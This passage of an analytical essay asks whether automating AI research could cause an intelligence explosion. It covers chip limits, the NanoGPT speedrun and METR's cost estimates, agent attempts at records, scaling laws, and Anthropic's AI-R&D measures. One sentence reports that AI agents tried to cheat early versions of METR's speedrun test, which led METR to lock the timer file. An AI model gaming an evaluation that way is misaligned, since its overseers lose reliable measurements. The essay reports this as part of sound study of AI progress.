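If each generation includes a fixed year, infinitely fast designers would still need ten years for a thousandfold gain. Yudkowsky asks whether minds that think a million times as fast as people, fitting a year of thought into 31 seconds, would really need 18 months to produce their next generation of hardware. They surely would not, but they might need most of a year, and he acknowledges that they would also need faster tools and instruments. AI already helps to design chips, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests that AI could also speed up robotics and so automate chip production. Until that happens, the fixed part of each generation is likely to be large.

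A project can get more computing power by buying more chips, even if the chips don't improve. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that the number of AI chips produced doubles roughly every year, so a company that could run 270 million AI workers one year could run about 540 million the next. That growth is faster than Moore's law ever was, but it depends more on money and factory space than on research. Few AI developers own chip factories, so most would have to order from manufacturers that also supply their rivals.

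Physics also limits how far the loop could run. The closest wires on a leading chip are about 23 nanometres apart, and the smallest repeating block of a silicon crystal is about half a nanometre wide. Even if engineers could bring the wires that close together, the density of a flat layer could double only about 11 more times, and *r* would have to fall below 1 well before the last doubling. Engineers can stack layers, but the heat from each layer has to escape through the others.

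## The NanoGPT speedrun: a public record of improvements one by one

A better training method, unlike a better chip, can be used as soon as someone finds it. Large AI companies keep most of their methods secret, but the researcher Keller Jordan runs a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Contributors publish the code behind nearly every record, so anyone can see how much time each change saved.

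Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun try to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 processors (Jordan, 2024, *Modded-NanoGPT*). Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text outside its training data. At a loss of 3.28, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 27. Contestants may change almost anything except the text. The target comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose copy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, reached about that loss in 45 minutes.

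### From 45 minutes to a minute and a half

Contributors shortened training in many ways. Some changed the network's design, for example by adding connections that let information skip layers. Jordan and others wrote Muon, a new optimizer (the rule that adjusts the network after each batch of text), which cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Others did the arithmetic with less precise numbers or switched to faster software. One new software library helped cut the time from 7.2 minutes to 5.

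By early 2025 the training time had fallen to three minutes, a 15-fold speedup. The network needed 0.73 billion tokens to reach the target, compared with 10 billion for Karpathy's version, so nearly all of the speedup came from learning more from each token. The number of calculations fell about as fast as the training time, according to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*.

The table groups the records up to March 2026. The early times come from Jordan's list and the last one from METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Jordan re-timed record 21 under stricter rules, so the last row starts at a slightly longer time than the second row ends at.

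| Records | Dates | Training time, minutes | Average cut per record | Average days between records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 12 | May to November 2024 | 45 to 5.0 | 18% | 16 |
| 13 to 21 | November 2024 to January 2025 | 5.0 to 2.9 | 6% | 8 |
| 22 to 78 | February 2025 to March 2026 | 3.0 to 1.4 | 1.3% | 7 |

New records kept arriving about once a week on average, but the cuts in time shrank steeply, even as percentages. The pace was also uneven. The record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by a fifth in three months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes behind the fall, each of which saved between half a second and four seconds. One reader of the post had thought the contest was saturated.

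### What one per cent costs

To tell whether recalcitrance rose as the gains shrank, we also need to know how much work each gain took. METR (2026) tried to estimate this in July 2026. Its analysis covers 82 records up to April 2026, which together made training 33 times as fast.

METR first interviewed two of the most active contributors about six of their records. These took 142 hours of work in all and cut training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. Individual records ranged from about 4 hours per 1% to more than 50. METR then had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the code and discussion behind each record and estimate the hours, which came to about 10 per 1%. The model's estimates for the six records were lower than the contributors' figures, so METR multiplied all of its estimates by 1.58, giving about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, each 1% costs $2,400, which METR rounds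 to $2,500.

The correction is based on six records, and METR's 95% interval for it is 1.07 to 2.62. A 1% gain could therefore cost anywhere from about $1,600 to $3,900. That range also leaves out some labor, because METR did not count the roughly 500 hours of background thinking and conversation that one contributor reported over the year. This is a large omission compared with METR's estimate of 1,650 hours for the whole contest.

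Before record 19, each 1% improvement cost around $200, so the cost has risen about twelvefold. But METR's earlier sorting of the records suggests that much of this rise came from contestants running out of ideas to borrow. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ones 3.0 times and original ones 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records was an original idea, compared with a third of the later ones. Original ideas took roughly eight times as much work per 1% as borrowed ones, because people outside the contest had already done most of the work on the borrowed ones.

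Since record 19, each 1% gain in training speed has taken roughly the same number of working hours. Percentage recalcitrance was therefore constant, and absolute recalcitrance fell as training got faster. In the economists' equation, this means β is about zero and the return to research, *r*, has no upper bound. METR doubts that the hours per 1% would stay constant over a wider range, and the evidence that they were constant here is thin. Training speed only about doubled over this period. If *r* were 1, the hours per 1% would have doubled too, and METR could have missed that. Contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and the language model could only roughly estimate those hours from the code that worked.

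Even a very high *r* would not have made the contest accelerate by itself. Faster training saves computing, but the two contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

As with machine-learned weather forecasts, one new method then made the steady pace of past improvements a poor guide to the next gain. By October 2026 the record was 39.9 seconds, and *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reports cutting it to 6.7 seconds by giving the network retrieved hints about n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens. This sixfold gain equals nearly 180 successive cuts of 1%. At METR's rate, those would have taken about 2,800 hours, more than METR's estimate for the entire contest up to April.

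### Six AI models start from record 78

METR also tested whether AI agents working on their own could improve the record more cheaply than people. Each of six models started from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds, and had up to $10,000 and five days. The agents could run experiments on 32 processors at once. Because agents had tried to cheat in early versions of the test, METR kept the timer in a file they could not edit. It also ran each claimed improvement more than 40 times, since training times vary by chance.

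METR summarises each model's result as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which the model and a person would achieve the same speedup. Below that budget the model achieves a larger speedup, and above it a person does. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were noise. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The table gives the two best results, with METR's check on how much they depend on the assumed cost of human work.

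| Model | Verified speedup | Horizon if people pay $1,000 per 1% | Horizon at $2,500 per 1% | Horizon at $10,000 per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

At $2,500 per 1%, people would have gained about 4% for $10,000. The agents' results also look worse if we count only the changes that the contest's maintainer would accept, which made up about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's faster data loading, but rejected a trick that works only for this exact target, which was to stop updating part of the network once the loss was within about a thousandth of it.

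METR thinks its setup was wasteful, because experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. A more efficient setup would lower the cost of each gain, but METR doubts it would raise the total speedup the agents reached.

Four of the first 77 official records credit an AI system alongside a person. Three of these cut the time by 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6% (*Aster*, 2026), about as much as a typical recent record. The fourth system found that the software had been ignoring one of its settings, which people had missed for months. Nobody outside the teams knows how many failed attempts came first. Wang (2026) reported a larger cut in June, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, by a system from the company Recursive.

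### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for why agents start well and then fall behind. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, though they find them slowly. An agent finds apples quickly but can reach only the low ones. Let *s* be the share of apples within the agent's reach, *x* the spending on people and *y* the spending on the agent, and let *p* and *q* be the rates at which each finds apples. Then

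share of apples left = s × e^(−px − qy) + (1 − s) × e^(−px)

The first term covers the improvements that both people and the agent can find, and the second covers those that only people can find. Suppose there are 100 possible improvements and the agent can find 30 of them. Per $1,000, people find improvements at a rate of 2% of all those remaining, while the agent's rate is 20% of the remaining ones within its reach.

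| Spending | Apples picked, agent alone | Apples picked, people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 19 | 10 |
| $10,000 | 26 | 18 |
| $17,000 | 29 | 29 |
| $40,000 | 30 | 55 |

In this example the expenditure horizon is about $17,000. The agent never gets past 30 apples, although someone who saw only the first $5,000 of spending might expect it to pick the whole tree for about $26,000. Running a second copy doesn't help, because both copies reach the same apples. The cheapest plan is to spend about $6,700 on the agent, which picks 22 apples, and then switch to people. People then pick the same percentage of the remaining apples per dollar as they would have without the agent, so the agent produces a single jump and the rate of progress afterwards is no higher than before.

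An early burst of AI-made improvements is therefore weak evidence of a lasting acceleration. It may only show how many easy improvements people had not yet made. A stall is also weak evidence that AI has reached its limit, since the next model may make improvements that current ones can't. If developers release models often enough, the separate jumps will look like a smooth trend, with a slope that depends on how quickly new models become able to make harder improvements.

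Cunningham and Shetty extend the model to agents that improve their own successors. Suppose the first agent picks 30 apples, and each apple an agent picks lets its successor reach half an apple more. The generations pick 30, 15, 7.5 and so on, and the total never exceeds 60. If each apple instead lets the successor reach 1.2 more, the second generation picks 36 and the third picks all that remain. The outcome depends on how many apples hang just above the current reach, which is hard to know until an agent gets there.

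Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) supports the idea of limited reach. The company, which sells computing power and does AI research, let GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 work for two weeks on another track of the contest. Contestants on this track try to reach the target in the fewest training steps by changing only the optimizer and related settings. The agents made about 10,000 training runs and beat the human record of 2,990 steps by 60, mostly by combining published methods. When the company required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

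Later models did much better on this track. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports what share of the gap each model closed between the starting point, about 3,290 steps, and the human record, which had meanwhile fallen to about 2,600. The models ran for different lengths of time, so the table also gives each model's result after 24 hours.

| Model | Share closed after 24 hours | Best share closed | Agent time, days |
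|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 |

Newer models reached higher, as the apple-picking model predicts, but they did not stall quickly. Fable 5 doubled its first-day gain over the following week. METR's curves for the newer models it tested also kept rising, with each doubling of spending adding a roughly similar amount. An agent with such a curve would still fall behind people at large budgets because its returns diminish faster, but more money would keep helping it, whereas more money would do nothing for an agent that had hit a ceiling. METR's $10,000 budgets were too small to settle whether agents hit a ceiling or just have faster-diminishing returns, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test Fable 5 or Opus 5.

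### A small model and a narrow target

The contest's model has 124 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, while the largest language models have hundreds of billions or more. Jordan agrees that some of the contest's methods are unlikely to work at large scale, but he tested others on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The October 2024 version of the code matched the performance of Karpathy's larger model at 40% of the cost, a 2.5-fold saving. That version was about 3.5 times as fast as the original on the small model, so only part of the gain survived a twelvefold increase in size. Muon has scaled better than most of the methods, since the developers of Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, also used it.

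The contest could also miss the most valuable ideas. METR cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the biggest efficiency gains come from methods that help more as models grow, and a contest with a small, fixed target gives no extra credit for that. Brunborg's method may instead help less as models grow, because a small network can't memorise many short phrases and so should gain more from hints about them than a large network that has already memorised them.

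Volunteers also choose their own problems, and METR had to assume a wage for them. A more serious difference is that a failed idea uses far less computing in the speedrun than it can at a frontier lab. A contestant can test an idea in a couple of minutes on a full machine, or more slowly on a single rented processor. METR notes that a frontier lab may have to spend millions of dollars on computing to find out whether a new training method works at full scale, and the figure of 16 hours per 1% leaves that cost out.

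## Frontier language models: what each gain has cost

The companies that build the largest language models spend far more on each improvement than the speedrun's volunteers do. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, the compute used to train leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, and staff numbers at the leading labs have grown two- or threefold a year since 2022. The models have improved throughout. To tell whether they have become harder to improve, we have to compare the size of the gains with the growth in effort, and both are hard to measure.

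### What a better prediction costs

In the first and usually longest stage of training, called pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Its loss falls in a regular way as developers use more compute. Researchers call this regularity a scaling law: the gap between the loss and a fixed floor shrinks as a power of the compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the best-known version, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, as

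compute = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (loss − 1.69)^6.5

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations in training. The floor of 1.69 exists because no model can always predict which word a writer will choose next.

The table shows what the formula gives for equal steps in loss.

| Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token | Compute, operations | Multiple of the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
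| 2.3 | 1 in 10 | 1.3 × 10²¹ | |
| 2.2 | 1 in 9.0 | 4.3 × 10²¹ | 3.2 |
| 2.1 | 1 in 8.2 | 1.8 × 10²² | 4.1 |
| 2.0 | 1 in 7.4 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 6.2 |
| 1.9 | 1 in 6.7 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 12.6 |

Each step lowers the loss by 0.1 but takes a larger multiple of compute than the one before. If developers raised compute 4.5-fold a year and never improved their methods, the first step would take about nine months and the final step about twenty. By this measure, recalcitrance rises even more steeply than for weather forecasts, where each equal step took the same multiple of compute.

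The steepness also depends on the text and on how developers split it into tokens. By DeepMind's formula, halving the distance to the floor takes about 90 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models on different data and got a flatter curve, where halving the distance takes about 1,700 times as much.

### From loss to capability

Nobody uses a language model for its loss, and a small drop in loss may make a large difference to what the model can do. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, therefore measures capability from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A single benchmark is useful only for a few years, because early models get almost everything wrong and later ones get almost everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks together by fitting one formula to 1,324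 scores from 179 models:

score = σ(α(C − D))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how widely the difficulty of its questions varies. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The result resembles an Elo rating, with benchmarks in place of opponents, and is likewise one of many possible scales.

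On this scale, capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Ho and colleagues found that, in three families of Meta models, each trained in the same way at several sizes, ten times as much compute added about 0.39 to capability. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. At that rate, developers would have needed about 520 times GPT-4's training compute to reach GPT-5's level with unchanged methods. This estimate is rough, since estimates from the individual families range from 190 to 6,300 times.

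So compute must grow by the same factor for each equal gain in capability, but by an increasing factor for each equal drop in loss. Both can be true if a given drop in loss adds more capability when the loss is already low. That seems plausible, since a model probably learns grammar and common phrases early and has only the harder patterns left to learn.

Epoch publishes a rescaled version of this measure as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). One unit of capability is about 23 ECI points, judging by the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 on both scales. Cunningham and colleagues compared many models and found that ECI rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Meta's model families imply a rise of only about 9 points. Later models usually had better methods as well as more compute, so a comparison across all models overstates the effect of compute.

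### How fast the methods have improved

Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach each loss in the table. The most widely cited estimate of their effect comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others. It analysed hundreds of past models and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, algorithmic efficiency grows about 2.8-fold a year, and methods appear to improve much faster than chips.

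Researchers make this estimate indirectly, by working out how much of the improvement came from extra compute and attributing the rest to better methods. If the developers with the most compute also tend to have the best methods, this calculation can overstate the gain from methods. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might cut the estimated total gain by about a factor of ten.

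Gundlach and colleagues instead tested the methods. They trained small transformers, the design behind today's language models, and removed one improvement at a time to measure how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements each cut the compute needed by less than half. The improvements and the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to transformers together made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes, the total was under 100-fold, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 study.

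Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap to the most important improvements helping more as models grow. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM nearly doubled with each tenfold increase in compute. They extrapolated this advantage to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the compute they take as typical of notable models in 2023, and got about 350-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text also helps more at scale, and adds a factor of 3.7. Their reconstructed total for 2012 to 2023 is 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

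This reconstruction depends on extending curves from models with fewer than 30 million parameters to models hundreds of times as large. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference in slope between transformers and LSTMs 25% smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, which includes the 2024 figure. Their work is therefore better evidence of where the gains came from than of their size.

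In a third kind of estimate, Ho and colleagues found that the compute a model needs to reach a given capability on their combined scale fell about sixfold a year. This figure depends heavily on how much capability rises with compute. If it rises little, better methods must explain most of the progress, and the estimated growth in efficiency is high. The three model families from Meta give estimates of 4-fold, 5-fold and 20-fold a year, and statistical uncertainty widens the range to between 1-fold and 50-fold.

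Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of how fast efficiency grows across the whole process of making a model. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate 3.5-fold a year, and Anson Ho's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026) gives 10-fold.

### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates partly measure different things. The 2024 study and Gundlach and colleagues cover only pre-training, while the broader estimates include the later stages, in which developers train a model to follow instructions and reason. Much recent progress came from those stages. Some studies also count cleaner training text as a better method, while Gundlach and colleagues left it out of their reconstruction.

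Scale matters as well. If the best methods help large models more than small ones, no single number describes their progress. Gundlach and colleagues' limit of 100-fold in eleven years for small models works out at no more than 1.5-fold a year, compared with their 2.1-fold for models that kept up with the growth in compute. (Cunningham and colleagues quote the second figure as 2.5.)

Measured efficiency can grow even when nobody has had a new idea. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token and so need about half as much compute as ordinary transformers. If developers build these models at ever larger sizes and change nothing else, their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage increases with size, but it doesn't grow at all compared with ordinary transformers.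 Using the first figure to measure research productivity would therefore count the effect of buying more chips as research progress.

### The return to research

We estimate the return to research, *r*, by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort, as with chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, reports Epoch AI's estimates for several kinds of software, which measure effort by the number of researchers in each field. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho explain the method in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024).

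| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data needed for learning by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Testing whether a set of logical conditions can all hold | 3.5 |

Image recognition is the closest of these to language models, and its 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4. For language models, Forethought had only a preliminary analysis from Epoch, which suggested a value at least as high.

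Forethought then adjusts *r* upward for two reasons. Improvements made after pre-training multiply those made during it, which might as much as double *r*. New abilities that don't show up as savings in compute might double it again. This brings the best guess to between 1 and 4, but both adjustments are judgment calls, and the second assumes that we can convert a new ability into an equivalent amount of compute.

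Cunningham and colleagues get a lower figure from a shorter calculation. They assume that efficiency, staff and computing power each tripled every year, so *r* is about 1. The table applies their calculation to the other efficiency estimates. The last column shows *r* if effort only doubled each year, the low end of the estimates for staff.

| Source of the efficiency estimate | Growth a year | r if effort tripled | r if effort doubled |
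|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, notable models | 2.1-fold | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024 | 2.8-fold | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | 10-fold | 2.1 | 3.3 |

The first three rows compare efficiency up to 2023 with staff growth that Epoch and others measured mostly afterwards. If the number of researchers grew more slowly before 2022, those values of *r* are too low. Even if the dates matched, the range would still include values above and below 1. Errors of this size determine whether *r* is above or below 1 for AI software, but they made little difference for chips, where an *r* of 5 is far above that threshold.

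### Staff and compute grew together

A more basic objection is that labs added staff and chips at the same time. If staff, chips and efficiency all tripled every year, the researchers might have produced the whole gain, with the chips adding nothing, or most of it might have come from the extra experiments the chips allowed. Both explanations fit the record equally well, but they lead to opposite predictions about a lab that suddenly gains a million AI researchers and no chips.

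The difference affects how high *r* has to be. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training leading models. Suppose staff account for a third of research effort and compute for the rest, and AI systems replace the staff on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers but raises total effort by only 26%, since the cube root of 2 is about 1.26. Progress therefore accelerates only if *r* exceeds 3.

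Forethought points out that better methods also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a researcher can train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, many more people can run experiments on models of that quality. If the compute needed for every experiment fell in proportion to efficiency gains, doubling efficiency would double the number of experiments as well as researchers, and the threshold would return to 1. But a lab that has to test ideas on models nearly as large as its largest gains much less. The threshold therefore probably lies between 1 and 3, depending on how well small experiments predict large ones. Final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, which suggests that experiments matter a great deal.

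Methods that work best at large scale pose a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme model in which capability is the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*, where *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is training compute. If *A* is 100 and *T* is 10, capability is 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, but raising *T* to 20 increases it to 400. A lab with fixed compute would soon stop gaining from better methods, because they help only while *A* is below *T*.

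They also suggest a way the record could mislead us in the other direction. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would work better with more compute. If compute stopped growing, they would have reason to look for other kinds of methods. The NanoGPT speedrun gives this some support. Its contestants worked at one small size and still made training 33 times as fast in about two years, though they borrowed many of their early ideas from researchers with larger budgets.

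With hardware fixed, Forethought lowers its best guess for *r* from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2. It doesn't derive the correction from data. If the first doubling of software takes a month, ten doublings take 3.3 months at the top of the new range and 85 years at the bottom. Even if *r* is below 1, progress could be fast at first. Forethought calculates that with an *r* of 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year before slowing down.

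Separating the effects of staff and computing power requires changing one without the other. Cunningham and colleagues propose that labs randomly vary each team's staff and computing power or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### Whether output slowed

The capability index shows no slowdown. Epoch AI's *AI Capabilities Progress Has Sped Up* estimates that the best ECI score has grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra.

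Ho and colleagues also date the change of pace to April 2024, but they treat it cautiously. On simulated data in which progress never sped up, their method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. In the real data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Epoch estimates that the switch to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but these models use much more compute for each answer. ECI doesn't account for speed or price, so part of the faster growth comes from shifting compute from training to use.

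A benchmark index also needs hard enough questions. At the end of 2025, Ho and colleagues judged the hardest benchmarks well beyond the best models. One of these was the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

The nearest measure of open-ended planning is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Most of METR's tasks involve software. Longer ones usually have more steps, and an agent has to notice and repair its own mistakes along the way, as in the 20-step plan discussed earlier. These are METR's figures:

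| Model | Release | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first three rows predate METR's March 2026 correction to its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, reported that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. In May, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the stricter horizon at 80% success.

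METR says that time horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it described its June result for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. We therefore can't tell from time horizons whether planning ability has improved faster, more slowly or at the same rate since the spring of 2026. ECI might be a substitute, because Ho and colleagues found that it explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. By their formula, a gain of 15 ECI points a year would mean that the horizon doubles about every three and a half months. But they fitted the formula to much shorter tasks than current models can do, and nobody has checked it on tasks that take a working week.

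METR's tasks also have checkable results, and a model needs to succeed only half the time. A long horizon on such tasks is weaker evidence that a model could run a company or seize power, where it may not learn for months that an early step went wrong.

### Whether each step took more effort

ECI has grown by about 14 points a year since late 2024, but the effort behind each point has risen. If staff and chips tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, each point in the second year took about three times as much effort as each point in the first. If effort only doubled, each point took twice as much. Either way, progress stayed steady because companies kept adding effort.

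Whether time horizons are getting harder to extend depends on the unit we use. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold a year. With effort tripling over the same year, each doubling takes three times as much effort as it did a year earlier, but each additional hour takes less than half as much. We can't tell from either figure whether AI could drive its own progress, because that depends on how much more research a model does when its horizon doubles.

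Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, or about 13 ECI points, and that better methods would have supplied about 0.3 of those units at fixed compute. By this rough estimate, progress would continue at a little over half its pace if compute stopped growing. This assumes that researchers would have found the same improvements without larger machines to test them on. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that they might not have, because the most valuable methods look unimpressive at small scale.

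## AI research done by AI, 2025 to 2026

The return to research measures how much progress a given growth in effort has produced. Whether AI can drive its own progress also depends on how much research effort a better model adds. Until 2025 there was little to measure, because models wrote very little of the code behind their successors. Models now write most of that code at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and the company has begun to publish measures of how much of its research they do.

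### What the companies measure

Most of the figures in the table come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The last row is the company's R&D Automation Index. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell 2026) covered the index when it came out in September.

| Measure | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
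| Lines merged per engineer per day | 1 (set at the 2024 level) | 8, second quarter of 2026 |
| Speedup of the code that trains a small model | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 |
| How often Claude's next research step beat the researcher's | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |

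Anthropic says the eightfold rise in lines of merged code, which is code that has passed review and joined its main codebase, almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since counting lines measures only quantity. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned an engineer to the job for that long, so the fixes were worth much less to its research than four years of an engineer's work.

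In its training-code test, Anthropic has each new model make a small training program run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends on how much waste the starting code contains, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. The rise from 3 to 52 times as fast is good evidence that models have become much better at improving a program against a clear score.

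The test of research judgment used 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, then chose between the model's step and the researcher's. The 64% win rate for the models' suggestions doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than its researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won about 20% of the time.

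The R&D Automation Index has a similar problem, because Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece of work. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Even an accurate figure would show only who led the research. If Claude led a quarter of the projects at the same speed as a person, output would not change.

OpenAI announced on September 6th, 2026 that it had built what it calls an automated research intern. The company means a system that does well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. This was its own measurement, and Help Net Security reported that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI is aiming for an automated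 AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### Whether progress has doubled

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true factor above two plausible.

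METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff, and arrived at a higher figure in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. The main evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

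This estimate depends heavily on which models and tests go into the index. Other reasonable choices gave METR anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Epoch's public index shows no acceleration at all, since it has grown by a steady 14 points or so a year since late 2024. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is clear only when we include models that Anthropic has not released. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.)

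The two indexes also gave different results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026. It was roughly on trend on Epoch's index, by outside estimates, but on Anthropic's it made about six months' worth of progress in two months, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks. If so, the progress of Anthropic's models has sped up mainly on the work most useful for AI research.

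METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI caused about 80% of it. Outsiders can't check either judgment properly because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to a note at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Following 1% around the loop

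Even a confirmed doubling would not show that AI can keep speeding up its own progress without more staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues work out what would. In their model, better methods make models more capable, more capable models add to the research effort, and more research effort finds better methods. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The strength of the loop is the product:

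return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability

If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one and progress keeps accelerating.

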